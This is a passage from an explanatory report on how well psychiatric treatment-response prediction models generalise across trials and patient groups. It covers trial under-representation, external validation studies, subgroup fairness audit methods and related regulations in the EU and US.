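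The share of participants from low- and middle-income countries can't be worked out from these figures, and no survey appears to have measured it directly. It could be well above the 0.6% from Africa and Latin America, because the 6% from Asia and the Middle East includes both rich and poor countries. Another 30% of participants were in trials that spanned continents, and some of them probably lived in middle-income countries. Of the 62 trials of internet-based therapy covered by De Jesús-Romero and colleagues, two recruited in China, one in Colombia, and the rest only in high-income countries.

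The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. Owusu-Addo, Bennor and colleagues (2024), in *Recruitment, retention and reporting of variables related to ethnic diversity*, combined 62 reviews across medicine, covering more than 14,000 studies, and found only five studies with sites in Africa. That is probably a large undercount of African research, since Bellato and colleagues found 12 African trials of psychiatric drugs alone. Nearly all of the 62 reviews had searched only for work in English.

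### Patients whom trials turn away

Many exclusions are unrelated to ethnicity or country. *What Did STAR*D Teach Us?* (2009) notes that most trials recruit by advertisement and often exclude people who have another physical or psychiatric illness or take other medicines. Researchers have reasons for such rules, although doctors still have to treat the people excluded. A suicidal patient might die while taking placebo, heavy drinking can obscure a drug's effect, and a new drug might harm a fetus.

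Wisniewski, Rush and colleagues (2009), in *Can phase III trial results of antidepressant medications be generalized*, measured the effect of trial entry rules using STAR*D, a depression trial with unusually broad criteria. Only 22.2% of its participants would have qualified for a typical phase III trial, the late-stage kind that companies run to win approval for a drug. Those who would have qualified had been ill for less time, and fewer had attempted suicide. On citalopram, 34.4% of them reached remission, compared with 24.7% of the others.

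A model trained only on patients who meet the usual criteria would therefore probably overestimate how well other patients would do. It is unclear whether it would also recommend the wrong drug for them. Everyone in this comparison took citalopram, so the ten-point gap could simply reflect that these patients do worse whichever treatment they receive.

Even STAR*D excluded people over 75, people who were pregnant, breastfeeding or dependent on drugs or alcohol, and people with physical conditions that made its medicines unsafe, according to *Anticipating depression trajectories by measuring plasticity and change through symptom network dynamics*. Because of these exclusions, a typical trial would probably admit less than 22% of all depressed patients. A dataset can also be mostly female and still contain no pregnant women, for whom the choice of drug is especially difficult.

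Eligibility rules can change a trial's ethnic mix even if they don't mention ethnicity. Suppose a trial excludes people with other illnesses, and this rules out 60% of majority patients but 75% of minority patients, because the minority is in poorer health. If the minority makes up 10% of all patients, it would make up only 6.5% of those eligible.

Separate trials for an excluded group may still include few of its minority members. Two of the British trials tested a programme of coordinated care for depression in older people, with average ages of 72 and 77. Of the 1,186 participants whose ethnicity the reports describe, 1,172 were White. Pooling these trials with those in younger adults would give a model data on many older patients and many minority patients, but almost none who were both.

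### Enough patients to compare

All these surveys count participants, but counts alone can't establish that a model works badly for underrepresented groups. A model trained without a group could still choose well for its members if they respond to each drug as everyone else does. Having little data from a group can make a model fail for them, and the failure is hard to detect because the test data also includes few of them.

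Reporting race does little to solve this if the numbers are too small to analyse. If 5% of participants were Black, as in Bellato and colleagues' depression trials, a 400-person trial of two antidepressants would have ten Black patients on each drug. The earlier two-drug example required about 75. Reaching that number would take eight such trials of the same two drugs, all of which recorded race.

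Even a trial that matched the census would include too few people from small groups to give reliable results for each. With the population shares given in the American review, a 400-person trial would have about 23 Asian Americans and four American Indians or Alaska Natives. Researchers who want an answer for a small group therefore have to recruit more than its proportional share or combine trials.

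According to NIMH, the US NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires publicly funded phase III trials to be able to examine whether effects differ between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups. Yet De Jesús-Romero and colleagues note that only 2.1% of the psychotherapy trials in Polo and colleagues' review reported effects by ethnic group. The law did not cover all of those trials, but better reporting seems rarely to have led to a comparison of effects between groups.

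Antipsychotic trials have enough Black participants to compare their response to the drugs with that of White participants. *Ethnic differences in response to atypical antipsychotics in patients with schizophrenia* (Storosum, Steinz and colleagues, 2023) analysed individual data from 2,552 White and 1,328 Black patients in 18 placebo-controlled trials that companies had submitted to the Dutch regulator. The drugs' average benefit over placebo differed between the two groups by 0.6 points on a symptom scale that runs from 18 to 126, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points in one direction to 1.4 in the other.

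Storosum and colleagues conclude that antipsychotics are equally effective in Black and White patients. The results for average symptoms support this fairly well, but those for response, meaning an improvement of more than 30%, are much less precise. The ratio between the two groups' odds ratios for response was 0.88, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.50, so a substantial difference remains possible. The analysis also pooled five drugs whose names the companies kept confidential, so it can't show whether Black patients do better on one antipsychotic than on another, which is information a treatment-selection model would need. Another 13.4% of patients in the full dataset were Asian, Hispanic, Native American or of other ethnicities, but each trial had too few of them to analyse.

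## Tests of treatment-response models in new trials

External validation tests a model in a second trial, at different clinics and often in a different country. Surveys of trial participants can't measure how much worse a model does for people missing from its training data, but external validation comes closer. Nearly all such tests use models that predict whether a patient will recover, not which drug would help them most.

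### Five antipsychotic trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used five trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia, all funded by the drug company Janssen. Each trial compared an antipsychotic with placebo and rated symptoms on the same scale at four weeks. The trials differed mainly in whom they enrolled. One enrolled people in a first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Of 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents, 1,513 had ratings at both the start and four weeks.

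The models had 217 predictors, including demographic details, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, and blood and urine tests. Some predictors let a characteristic affect the prediction differently for patients on the drug and patients on placebo, so the models could in principle learn effect modifiers. The models used elastic net regression, which limits overfitting by shrinking the weights of weak predictors and dropping many of them. They predicted remission at four weeks, meaning the core symptoms of schizophrenia were mild or absent. Remission rates ranged from 24% in the older adults to 47% in the first-episode patients.

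| Patients used to test the model | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients who trained it | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

The second row comes from cross-validation, in which researchers split a trial's patients into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Many published models are tested only this way. Even the 60% is probably slightly too high, because the team chose the elastic net's settings using results from the same held-out patients.

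A balanced accuracy of 54% is of very little use. If 34 of 100 patients remit, a model with 54% sensitivity and 54% specificity will classify 54 patients correctly, while a coin flip would classify 50 correctly. PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) reported that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials, which is too harsh, since the average was above 50% and a few tests beat chance.

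The number of tests above chance is also a poor guide to how well the models predict, because some of the trials were small. In the trial of older adults, only 24 of 99 patients remitted, so a model with a true balanced accuracy of 60% would miss statistical significance more often than not. The low averages are stronger evidence, and the same pattern appeared with three other definitions of improvement and with random forests, a more flexible algorithm. Chekroud co-founded a company that matches patients to mental health treatments, so he had no obvious interest in finding that such models fail.

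Training on four trials worked no better than training on one, although more varied training data is the usual remedy for under-representation. When the team left out the teenagers' trial, the other four included hardly any teenagers, so the team tested the model on a group that was almost absent from its training data. Adding minority patients to a dataset, so that the model trains on some members of every group, might still help.

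Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. One is that the patients may have differed too much, because a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. The three successful pairings were all between trials in adults, which fits this explanation, but the pattern did not hold consistently for other definitions of improvement.

The trials may also have collected too little data, or the wrong kind. They had no information on patients' social circumstances, which earlier research had found to predict outcomes in first-episode psychosis.

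Finally, outcomes may depend on a trial's recruitment, entry rules and treatment protocol. Everyone in a trial shares these conditions, so a model trained on one trial can't learn how they affect outcomes. The five trials were more standardised than ordinary care, so differences between clinics would probably be larger than those between the trials.

Part of the drop might come from the cut-off above which a model predicts remission, since balanced accuracy depends on that cut-off as well as on how the model ranks patients. A model from the first-episode trial, where 47% remitted, would tend to predict too many remissions among the older adults even if it ranked them correctly. Adjusting the cut-off to local remission rates would correct this, but not a poor ranking.

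### Two trials where prediction held up

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, had more success with two other trials. CATIE was an American trial in people with established schizophrenia, and EUFEST was a European trial in people with first-episode psychosis. The team trained one set of models on 594 CATIE patients and another on 323 EUFEST patients, using 91 predictors that both trials had recorded. They then tested each set on patients from the other trial.

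The two groups of patients were very different. The average age was 41 in CATIE and 26 in EUFEST. At three months, 30.5% of CATIE patients and 67.8% of EUFEST patients were in remission. In CATIE, 64.6% of patients were White, compared with 95.7% in EUFEST, so EUFEST had only about 14 patients who were not White.

| Outcome at three months | CATIE model in CATIE | CATIE model in EUFEST | EUFEST model in EUFEST | EUFEST model in CATIE |
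|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 69.0% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| Total symptom score (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The EUFEST remission model performed slightly better in CATIE than in its own trial, although almost all the patients it was trained on were White and more than a third of CATIE's patients were not. This is some evidence that a model trained on a nearly all-White sample can still be useful in a mixed one.

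The predicted probabilities transferred less well. The CATIE model overestimated the risk that EUFEST patients would not remit, and the EUFEST model underestimated it in CATIE. Coutts and colleagues suggest that doctors could use such a model to identify patients for earlier treatment with clozapine. If the model overestimates their risk, patients could be given clozapine, which has serious side effects, when an ordinary antipsychotic would have worked. The model would also overestimate risk for any group that remits more often than the training patients. The team recommends recalibrating the model locally before use.

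### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used the same symptom criteria for remission, so the definition can't explain the difference by itself. A more likely cause is how much patients' severity varied at the start, because a patient who begins with mild symptoms is already close to meeting those criteria. The standard deviation of the starting score was between 9 and 14 points in the five Janssen trials, compared with 18 in CATIE and 20 in EUFEST.

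Suppose each extra point on the starting score adds 0.6 points to the later score, and everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 13 points. The correlation between starting and later scores is then 0.64 in a trial where starting scores have a standard deviation of 18, and 0.45 in a trial where they have a standard deviation of 11. Later scores look much more predictable in the first trial, even though the relationship is the same in both. Similarly, a model can seem less accurate in one group of patients simply because they all started out about equally ill.

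Percentage change is a fairer test of how well a model predicts recovery, because starting with mild symptoms no longer guarantees a good outcome. Coutts and colleagues' models predicted percentage change poorly. In the other trial, the correlations of 0.20 and 0.14 correspond to about 4% and 2% of the variation between patients. Their models for response, commonly defined as a 25% reduction in symptoms, could not predict it at all in that trial. The two studies' findings on improvement are therefore largely consistent.

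In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the current severity of patients' depression from five variables: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. Correlations between estimated and measured severity ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 across nine outside samples. But estimating current severity from other current problems is much easier than predicting how a patient will respond to a drug.

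Coutts and colleagues argue that their remission models draw on more than how ill patients were at the start. They divided patients into four bands by starting severity and measured accuracy within each. The CATIE model's balanced accuracy fell from 69% overall to between 50% and 62% within the bands, which means that much of its accuracy came from starting severity. The EUFEST model scored between 54% and 69%, with an average close to its overall figure, so starting severity seems to explain less of its accuracy.

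The remaining accuracy may come from information that the Janssen trials lacked. A test of mental speed was among the most important predictors of remission in both trials, as was unemployment in EUFEST. These findings support Chekroud and colleagues' second explanation. But unemployment is a proxy for poverty, so including it may make a model more accurate but less fair.

The longer follow-up might also have helped, since some patients who will eventually remit have not done so after four weeks, but the evidence is mixed. When the team used the models to predict remission at 12 months, the CATIE model's balanced accuracy was 66.3%, close to its three-month figure, but the EUFEST model's fell to 57.1%. Nobody has varied the follow-up, the predictors and the spread of severity one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

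### Accuracy by ethnicity and sex

Coutts and colleagues also compared accuracy between groups within each trial. In CATIE, the remission model's balanced accuracy was 69.5% in the 384 White patients and 66.7% in the 210 other patients (P = 0.06). For total symptom score, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.37 (P = 0.007). The trial had too few Black, Asian and other patients to analyse them separately, so their combined result could hide poor accuracy in one of these groups.

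The P values make these gaps look more certain than they are. The team split the patients into ten parts and repeated this ten times, which gave 100 accuracy figures for each group. They then tested these figures as if they were 100 independent results, but the same patients recur in all ten rounds and the training sets overlap heavily. Repeating the split another hundred times would lower the P values further, even though it would add no new patients.

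The uncertainty is better estimated from the number of patients. If about 30% of each ethnic group remitted, the standard error of the 2.8-point gap is about 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 6 points in favour of the non-White patients to 11 points in favour of the White patients. The result is consistent with equal accuracy and also with a gap large enough to matter.

The gaps between men and women were larger. The CATIE model's balanced accuracy for remission was 71.0% in men and 63.3% in women, with a published P value of 0.000003. But an interval for this difference, calculated from the number of patients, runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of women to 17 in favour of men. In EUFEST, balanced accuracy was 66.1% in men and 61.8% in women, and the interval is wider. Both trials suggest that accuracy is lower in women, but neither establishes this.

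The paper reports inconsistent results for total symptom score in CATIE. The text gives a correlation of 0.64 for men and 0.40 for women, but the table reverses these figures. The table is probably wrong, since performance was generally better in men according to the discussion, but this result can't support a claim about either sex until someone corrects the error.

Coutts and colleagues suggest that the CATIE model did worse in women because women made up only about a quarter of the sample. That explanation fits EUFEST less well, because 44% of its patients were women. Another possibility is that women responded better than the model predicted. In women, 73.5% of the EUFEST model's errors were predictions of non-remission for patients who did remit, compared with 56.9% in men, although this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, using the model to choose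 patients for clozapine would expose more women to the drug unnecessarily.

Accuracy also varied between drugs. The EUFEST model's balanced accuracy was 75.0% for patients on haloperidol and 53.5% for those on quetiapine, with just over 60 patients in each group. A doctor who used such a model to compare the two drugs would have a fairly informative prediction for haloperidol but one close to chance for quetiapine.

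### Tests in depression

Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, used data from two trials with 363 patients in total. Canadian patients in CAN-BIND-1 received escitalopram, while American patients in EMBARC were randomised to sertraline or placebo. The models predicted response, defined as at least a 50% fall in symptoms. Models using six clinical variables, including age, employment and initial severity, had a balanced accuracy of between 59% and 61% in patients on antidepressants whose data had not been used for training.

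Adding brain scans that measured how activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate varied with activity elsewhere in the brain raised the figure to between 63% and 71%. The 71% came from training on one group of EMBARC patients and testing on another, who had switched to sertraline after placebo failed, so it was not a test in a new trial. When the model was trained in one trial and tested in the other, the range was 63% to 65%. The result for the model trained in EMBARC and tested in CAN-BIND-1 is probably still too favourable, because the team had used the CAN-BIND-1 data to choose which brain connections to include.

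Zhukovsky and colleagues think their models did better than the schizophrenia models because the two depression trials enrolled similar patients and the team processed both datasets in the same way. They also tested the models on patients taking placebo, which helps separate predicting recovery from predicting a drug's benefit.

*Developing an Electroencephalography-Based Model for Predicting Response to Antidepressant Medication* used the same pair of trials to test predictions from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A 2026 study, *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression*, did something similar with scans of brain structure. The table compares both papers' results with those of Zhukovsky and colleagues.

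| Information used by the model | Balanced accuracy on the drug | Balanced accuracy on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data (sertraline) | 61% | 59% |
| Clinical data and brain connectivity (sertraline) | 63% | 55% |
| Clinical data and change by week two (sertraline) | 69% | 66% |
| Electrical activity of the brain (sertraline) | 64% | 49% |
| Brain structure (ketamine) | 60% | 41% |

The models that used only clinical data were almost as accurate for patients on placebo as for those on sertraline, so they seem mainly to predict recovery. This was true even of the most accurate one, which used data on how much patients had improved after two weeks. The last two models look more specific to the treatment. For electrical activity, the difference between the sertraline and placebo groups was statistically significant, but the interval for accuracy on sertraline was wide, from 54.5% to 72.8%.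 Neither result shows that the model could be used to choose between two active drugs.

Few models have had even this kind of test. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models that covered at least two drug treatments. Only seven studies included external validation, and those generally reported lower accuracy. The highest figures came from small studies that tested models only on their own data. The review found one model that ranked several drugs for each patient within a single system, and its developers had tested it only on held-out data from the trials used to train it.

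### Differences between trials and differences between groups

A model's failure in a new trial does not measure a racial or cultural gap. The Janssen trials differed in age, illness stage and setting, and Chekroud and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups. If a model trained on middle-aged adults fails in teenagers, the age difference could explain the failure even if both trials had the same ethnic mix. CATIE and EUFEST did differ in ethnic mix, but also in age, continent and previous illness, so a drop in accuracy between them would have had several possible causes.

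A model that succeeds in a new trial may still work less well for some patient groups. The EUFEST model's overall figure of 65.7% in CATIE would be consistent with about 70% in White patients and 58% in everyone else. Coutts and colleagues checked for differences between ethnic groups and described them as small, but their check has the same problem with overlapping data. The depression trials could not settle the question because their first-stage sertraline and escitalopram groups included only 27 Black patients in total.

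A better test would use a single trial and vary only which patients' data train the model. Researchers could train one model on White CATIE patients and another on an equally large mixed sample, then test both on held-out White and non-White patients from the same clinics. If the first model did worse than the second only for non-White patients, their absence from its training data would be the likely cause. But CATIE has only 210 non-White patients, so a gap in balanced accuracy of less than about nine points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

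## How an audit compares a model's errors across groups

Researchers can't always retrain a model on different patients, but they can check how well a finished model works for each group. A subgroup audit compares a model's errors between defined groups of patients. It requires the model's predictions, the recorded outcomes and each patient's group, but not the model's inner workings, so a hospital can audit a commercial product without the developer's help. The usual steps are:

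1. Name the decision that the model will inform, and the harm from each kind of error.
2. Choose the groups, including combinations such as Black women.
3. Find out who recorded the outcome, and how.
4. Measure discrimination and calibration in each group.
5. Measure error rates in each group at the cut-off the clinic will use.
6. Calculate whether using the model does more good than harm in each group.

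### From the decision to the error rates

Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, audited a model that predicts postpartum depression from 32 items in the health record, such as past mental illness and complications in pregnancy. Their hospital planned to offer flagged patients education, a social work referral or lifestyle counselling. The team prioritised sensitivity because an unneeded offer does little harm, whereas a missed patient may fall ill without help. If the hospital had planned to use the flags to decide which families social services should watch, false alarms would have done more harm than missed cases.

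The team compared White patients with everyone else. As with the combined non-White group in CATIE, this comparison could hide that a model missed many depressed Black patients but few depressed Asian patients. Auditors also need to choose the groups before they see any results, or they may choose a grouping that makes the model look good.

This audit took its outcome from diagnosis codes and the wording of clinicians' notes. It therefore counted a patient who hid her symptoms as healthy, and scored the model as correct for not flagging her.

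Auditors need to check both discrimination and calibration, because a model can rank a group's patients well and still overestimate all their chances. A model that gives everyone in a group the group's average chance is well calibrated for that group but cannot rank its patients, so its AUC there is 0.5.

Each figure needs a confidence interval, as does the gap between groups. Auditors often use the bootstrap to calculate one. They draw patients at random from the test data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the gap. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Redrawing patients avoids the mistake in the CATIE comparison, where repeated cross-validation counted the same people many times.

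### Four definitions of equal treatment

Suppose a model flags patients who are likely to stay depressed on their first drug. A true positive (TP) is a flagged patient who stays depressed, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged patient who recovers. A false negative (FN) is an unflagged patient who stays depressed, and a true negative (TN) is an unflagged patient who recovers. There are n patients in the group.

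| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | True-positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity | TP/(TP + FN) |
| Equalised odds | TPR and false-positive rate (FPR) | TP/(TP + FN) and FP/(FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right | TP/(TP + FP) |
| Statistical parity | Share of patients flagged | (TP + FP)/n |

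Equal opportunity is a suitable criterion when a model is used to decide who is offered treatment. If a nurse calls flagged patients every week, patients who need the calls should be equally likely to get them, whatever their group.

When a model's flag leads to a restriction, it wrongs the patients who didn't need one. For example, a doctor might supply only a week's tablets at a time to patients whom a model flags as likely to overdose. If the false-positive rate is equal across groups, which is one of the two requirements of equalised odds, patients who don't need the restriction are equally likely to face it in every group. Predictive parity matters too, because a low PPV in one group means that many of its flagged patients don't need the restriction.

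A model that flags patients for early treatment with clozapine should meet equalised odds in full, with the same rates of missed patients and false flags in every group. A missed patient stays ill on drugs that don't work, and a wrongly flagged patient risks serious side effects needlessly.

Statistical parity means flagging the same share of patients in each group, regardless of need. If depression is twice as common in one group, this would leave out many people who need help. The advantage of statistical parity is that it doesn't depend on the recorded outcome, which may be wrong.

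Auditors also have to decide how large a gap to tolerate. Following earlier research, Liu and colleagues accepted differences of up to 10 percentage points and, for the share of patients flagged, ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. A model can meet one of these limits and fail the other. If it flags 8% of non-White patients and 16% of White patients, the difference of 8 points is acceptable, but the ratio of 0.5 is too low.

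The audit measured equalised odds by averaging the gap in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If the true-positive rate is 15 points lower for non-White patients and the false-positive rate is 15 points higher, the model is worse for them on both measures, yet the average gap is zero, which counts as a perfect score. Reporting the two gaps separately is safer.

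### Why the definitions conflict

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a useful model can't satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds unless it never flags anyone wrongly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives the equation behind this conflict, in which p is the base rate, the share of the group with the outcome:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

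The table applies it to two invented groups of 1,000 patients. In both groups, the model has a true-positive rate of 70% and a PPV of 60%, so two of every five patients it flags are flagged wrongly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Patients without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

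This model meets equal opportunity and predictive parity. But among patients who don't have the outcome, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. No adjustment can remove that gap while the model still meets both criteria.

The same arithmetic underlies the dispute over COMPAS, the criminal justice algorithm. In the data that *Fair prediction with disparate impact* analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If PPVs and true-positive rates were equal across the two groups, those base rates would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the twofold gap in false-positive rates.

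A developer could equalise false-positive rates by setting a different cut-off for each group. Two patients with the same predicted risk might then get different care because of their ethnicity, which many people would also call unfair. Which definition of fairness should take priority depends on the harms involved, so auditors need to establish what the model is for before they look at its error rates.

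### Weighing the errors

Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one figure, according to how much harm each does. Let t be the risk at which a doctor would be undecided about acting. Then:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

If a doctor thinks extra support is worth offering at a 20% risk, t/(1 − t) is 1/4, so four unneeded offers cancel out one needed offer. Per 1,000 patients in group A, the model makes 350 needed offers and 233 unneeded ones, so its net benefit is 350 − 233/4, or about 292. Offering support to everyone would score higher, at 500 − 500/4, or 375. In group B, the model scores 175, compared with 125 for offering support to everyone.

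The model is therefore worth using in group B, but group A would do better without it, even though its sensitivity and PPV are the same in both groups. In group A, 36% of unflagged patients have the outcome, well above the 20% at which support is worthwhile, so a lower cut-off would help them.

The result also depends on what the flag is for. If the flag led to a restriction that doctors thought justified only at a risk of 80% or more, each false positive would count as much as four true positives. Net benefit would then be negative in both groups, so it would be better to restrict nobody.

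Liu and colleagues set their model's threshold below 50% because the hospital's offers would do little harm. Doctors and patients may disagree about the right threshold, and so may patients in different groups. Someone from a community where a psychiatric label carries heavy stigma might consider a false alarm much worse than the hospital does.

These calculations judge a model that flags patients for a single action, not one that chooses between drugs.

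### Too few patients to find a gap

Only patients who had the outcome count towards sensitivity. If a group has 40 such patients and the model flags 28, the model's sensitivity for that group is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 84%.

An audit can easily miss a serious problem when it includes few minority patients. If a model's true sensitivity is 70% in the majority and 55% in the minority, an audit of 400 majority and 40 minority patients with the outcome would find a statistically significant gap less than half the time.

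Narrowing the interval around a false-negative rate to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 patients with the outcome. In the 2019 hospital records that Liu and colleagues used, 9.8% of 8,007 patients had recorded postpartum depression. At that rate, auditors would need about 3,300 patients in each group. False-positive rates are usually more precise, because most patients don't have the outcome.

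Deciding beforehand how large a gap would be unacceptable, then checking whether the interval rules it out, is better than testing for any gap at all. Suppose sensitivity is 70% in a very large majority group and 68% in a minority group with 40 cases. The 2-point gap is far from significant, but its interval runs from about 12 points in the minority's favour to 16 in the majority's. If the limit was 10 points, the audit has not shown that the model is acceptable.

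### Combined groups and groups nobody named

Checking ethnicity and sex separately can miss a problem that affects only one combination of the two. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents free software for auditing such combinations and tests it on a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery within six months. The model identified 69% of the Black patients who needed surgery and 61% of the White patients, a gap of 8 percentage points. When patients were grouped by both race and gender, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 33 points.

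The model identified 45% of the White men who needed surgery, compared with 66% of Black women, 72% of Black men and 78% of White women. Audits of combined groups usually look for disadvantages that build up in minorities, but an auditor who checked only whether Black women did worse than everyone else would have missed the low rate for White men.

FairLogue also tests whether such gaps could be due to chance. It shuffles the group labels among patients 200 times and compares the observed gaps with those in the shuffled data, using error rates estimated from a model of the outcome. The resulting "u-values" were close to zero, which here means the gaps are consistent with chance. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values also fall towards zero when group and outcome are only weakly related, however biased the model is.

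A simpler calculation suggests their caution is justified. If 18.7% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, the gap between White women and White men is based on about 45 operations in each group. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 14 to 52 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even though this is the largest of six possible gaps.

Auditors who report the largest gap between groups need to allow for the number of groups compared, because the largest gap tends to grow with that number by chance, even when a model works equally well for all of them. Suppose the true sensitivity is 70% in every group and each group has 40 patients with the outcome. The gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity would average about 8 percentage points with two groups, 15 with four and 22 with ten. A larger gap in an audit that compares more groups is therefore not, by itself,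 evidence of hidden bias.

Some poorly served groups don't match any category an auditor would think to check. An auditor can look for them by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. A decision tree, for example, splits patients by one characteristic after another and might isolate people over 60 who live alone and have chronic pain. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, 760 groups combine two of them, so testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 38 false alarms even if the model had no real weakness. The auditor therefore has to search in one half of the patients and confirm the finding in the other.

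Multicalibration both finds and corrects a model's errors. The developer defines many overlapping groups, such as every combination of up to three recorded characteristics. An algorithm then searches for a group and a level of prediction at which the model's predictions are wrong by more than a set tolerance. For example, it might find that among women over 60 who are out of work and have a predicted 40% chance of remission, only 28% remit. It would then lower those predictions by 12 percentage points. The algorithm repeats this process until no error above the tolerance remains.

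The method works only for groups that are large enough and can be defined using the recorded characteristics. It also ensures good calibration but not good discrimination, so a model could pass even if its forecasts for patients in some group provided little more information than the group's average. Developers of a treatment-selection model would need to correct the forecasts for each drug separately.

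### Errors in the recorded outcome

Comparing errors across groups cannot reveal label bias, because the comparison assumes that the records are correct. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 patients are depressed in both a majority and a minority group, but doctors record every case in the majority and only half of the cases in the minority. Measured against those records, a model that reproduced them exactly would have a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of zero and perfect calibration in both groups, yet it would miss 150 depressed patients among every 1,000 patients in the minority group.

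A model that found all 300 depressed minority patients would look worse, because the audit would count the 150 whom doctors had missed as false positives. Its PPV would be 50% and its false-positive rate 18%. A developer who relied on that audit would choose the model that repeats the doctors' mistakes.

A statistical parity check would show that the first model flags 30% of the majority and 15% of the minority, but not whether depression is less common in the minority or doctors recognise it less often there.

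Independent re-rating can answer that question. Researchers draw a random sample from each group, and trained interviewers assess everyone in it without knowing the recorded diagnosis. The sample has to include people recorded as healthy, because the missed cases are among them. In this example, interviewing 300 of the 850 minority patients recorded as healthy would find depression in about 18%, give or take 4 points, while interviewing majority patients recorded as healthy would find almost none.

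Interviewers may share the original doctors' prejudices, so researchers sometimes have a second rater assess a transcript with clues to ethnicity removed. This doesn't help if the interview questions mean different things to people from different cultures.

Statistical adjustment is cheaper but more limited. Liu and colleagues thought their hospital's recorded rate of postpartum depression reflected how many patients got treatment, not how many were ill, so they weighted the training data for some versions of the model using a published rate of one in seven. This can correct the overall rate, but it can't identify the patients whom doctors missed or show whether more of them were Black.

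### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, calls for performance figures with confidence intervals for key subgroups. Under the checklist, authors should also state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment involved judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics, which would help readers look for label bias.

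PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for people who review such papers. Its questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis help them judge whether the results are trustworthy and apply to the patients they have in mind. Under the STANDING Together recommendations (2024), those who compile a health dataset should document which groups it includes, which are missing and what biases they know of, and developers should test their models in groups at risk of harm.

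None of the three sets a minimum number of patients per group or a maximum acceptable gap between groups. A paper can follow all three and still report an audit with too few patients to detect a gap.

### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this duty by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Other high-risk uses listed in the Act have until 2 December 2027. Software that recommends psychiatric drugs would usually have the 2028 deadline, because it would normally be a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

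The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. Even after 2028, the duty may not apply to some models. A model already on the market does not have to meet the new requirements until its developer significantly changes the design, and the European Commission can relax requirements where medical device law gives equivalent protection.

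The same amendment already makes audits easier by letting developers and hospitals process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, provided no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. The provision does not require hospitals to carry out an audit. The European Union bars anyone relying on it from passing the data to other parties, which could stop hospitals from pooling records to study small groups.

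In the United States, hospitals and clinics already have this duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations, in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), cover any tool that supports decisions about patient care. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

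HHS, the US health department, does not prescribe how organisations should identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. The law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* points out that HHS also doesn't say how often they must check a tool. A hospital could therefore argue that it had complied without calculating error rates by group. Most psychiatric models use age or sex, so the duty to identify and reduce risks would cover them. It would not cover a model that used none of the listed characteristics, even if postcode or past admissions carried much the same information. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a model.

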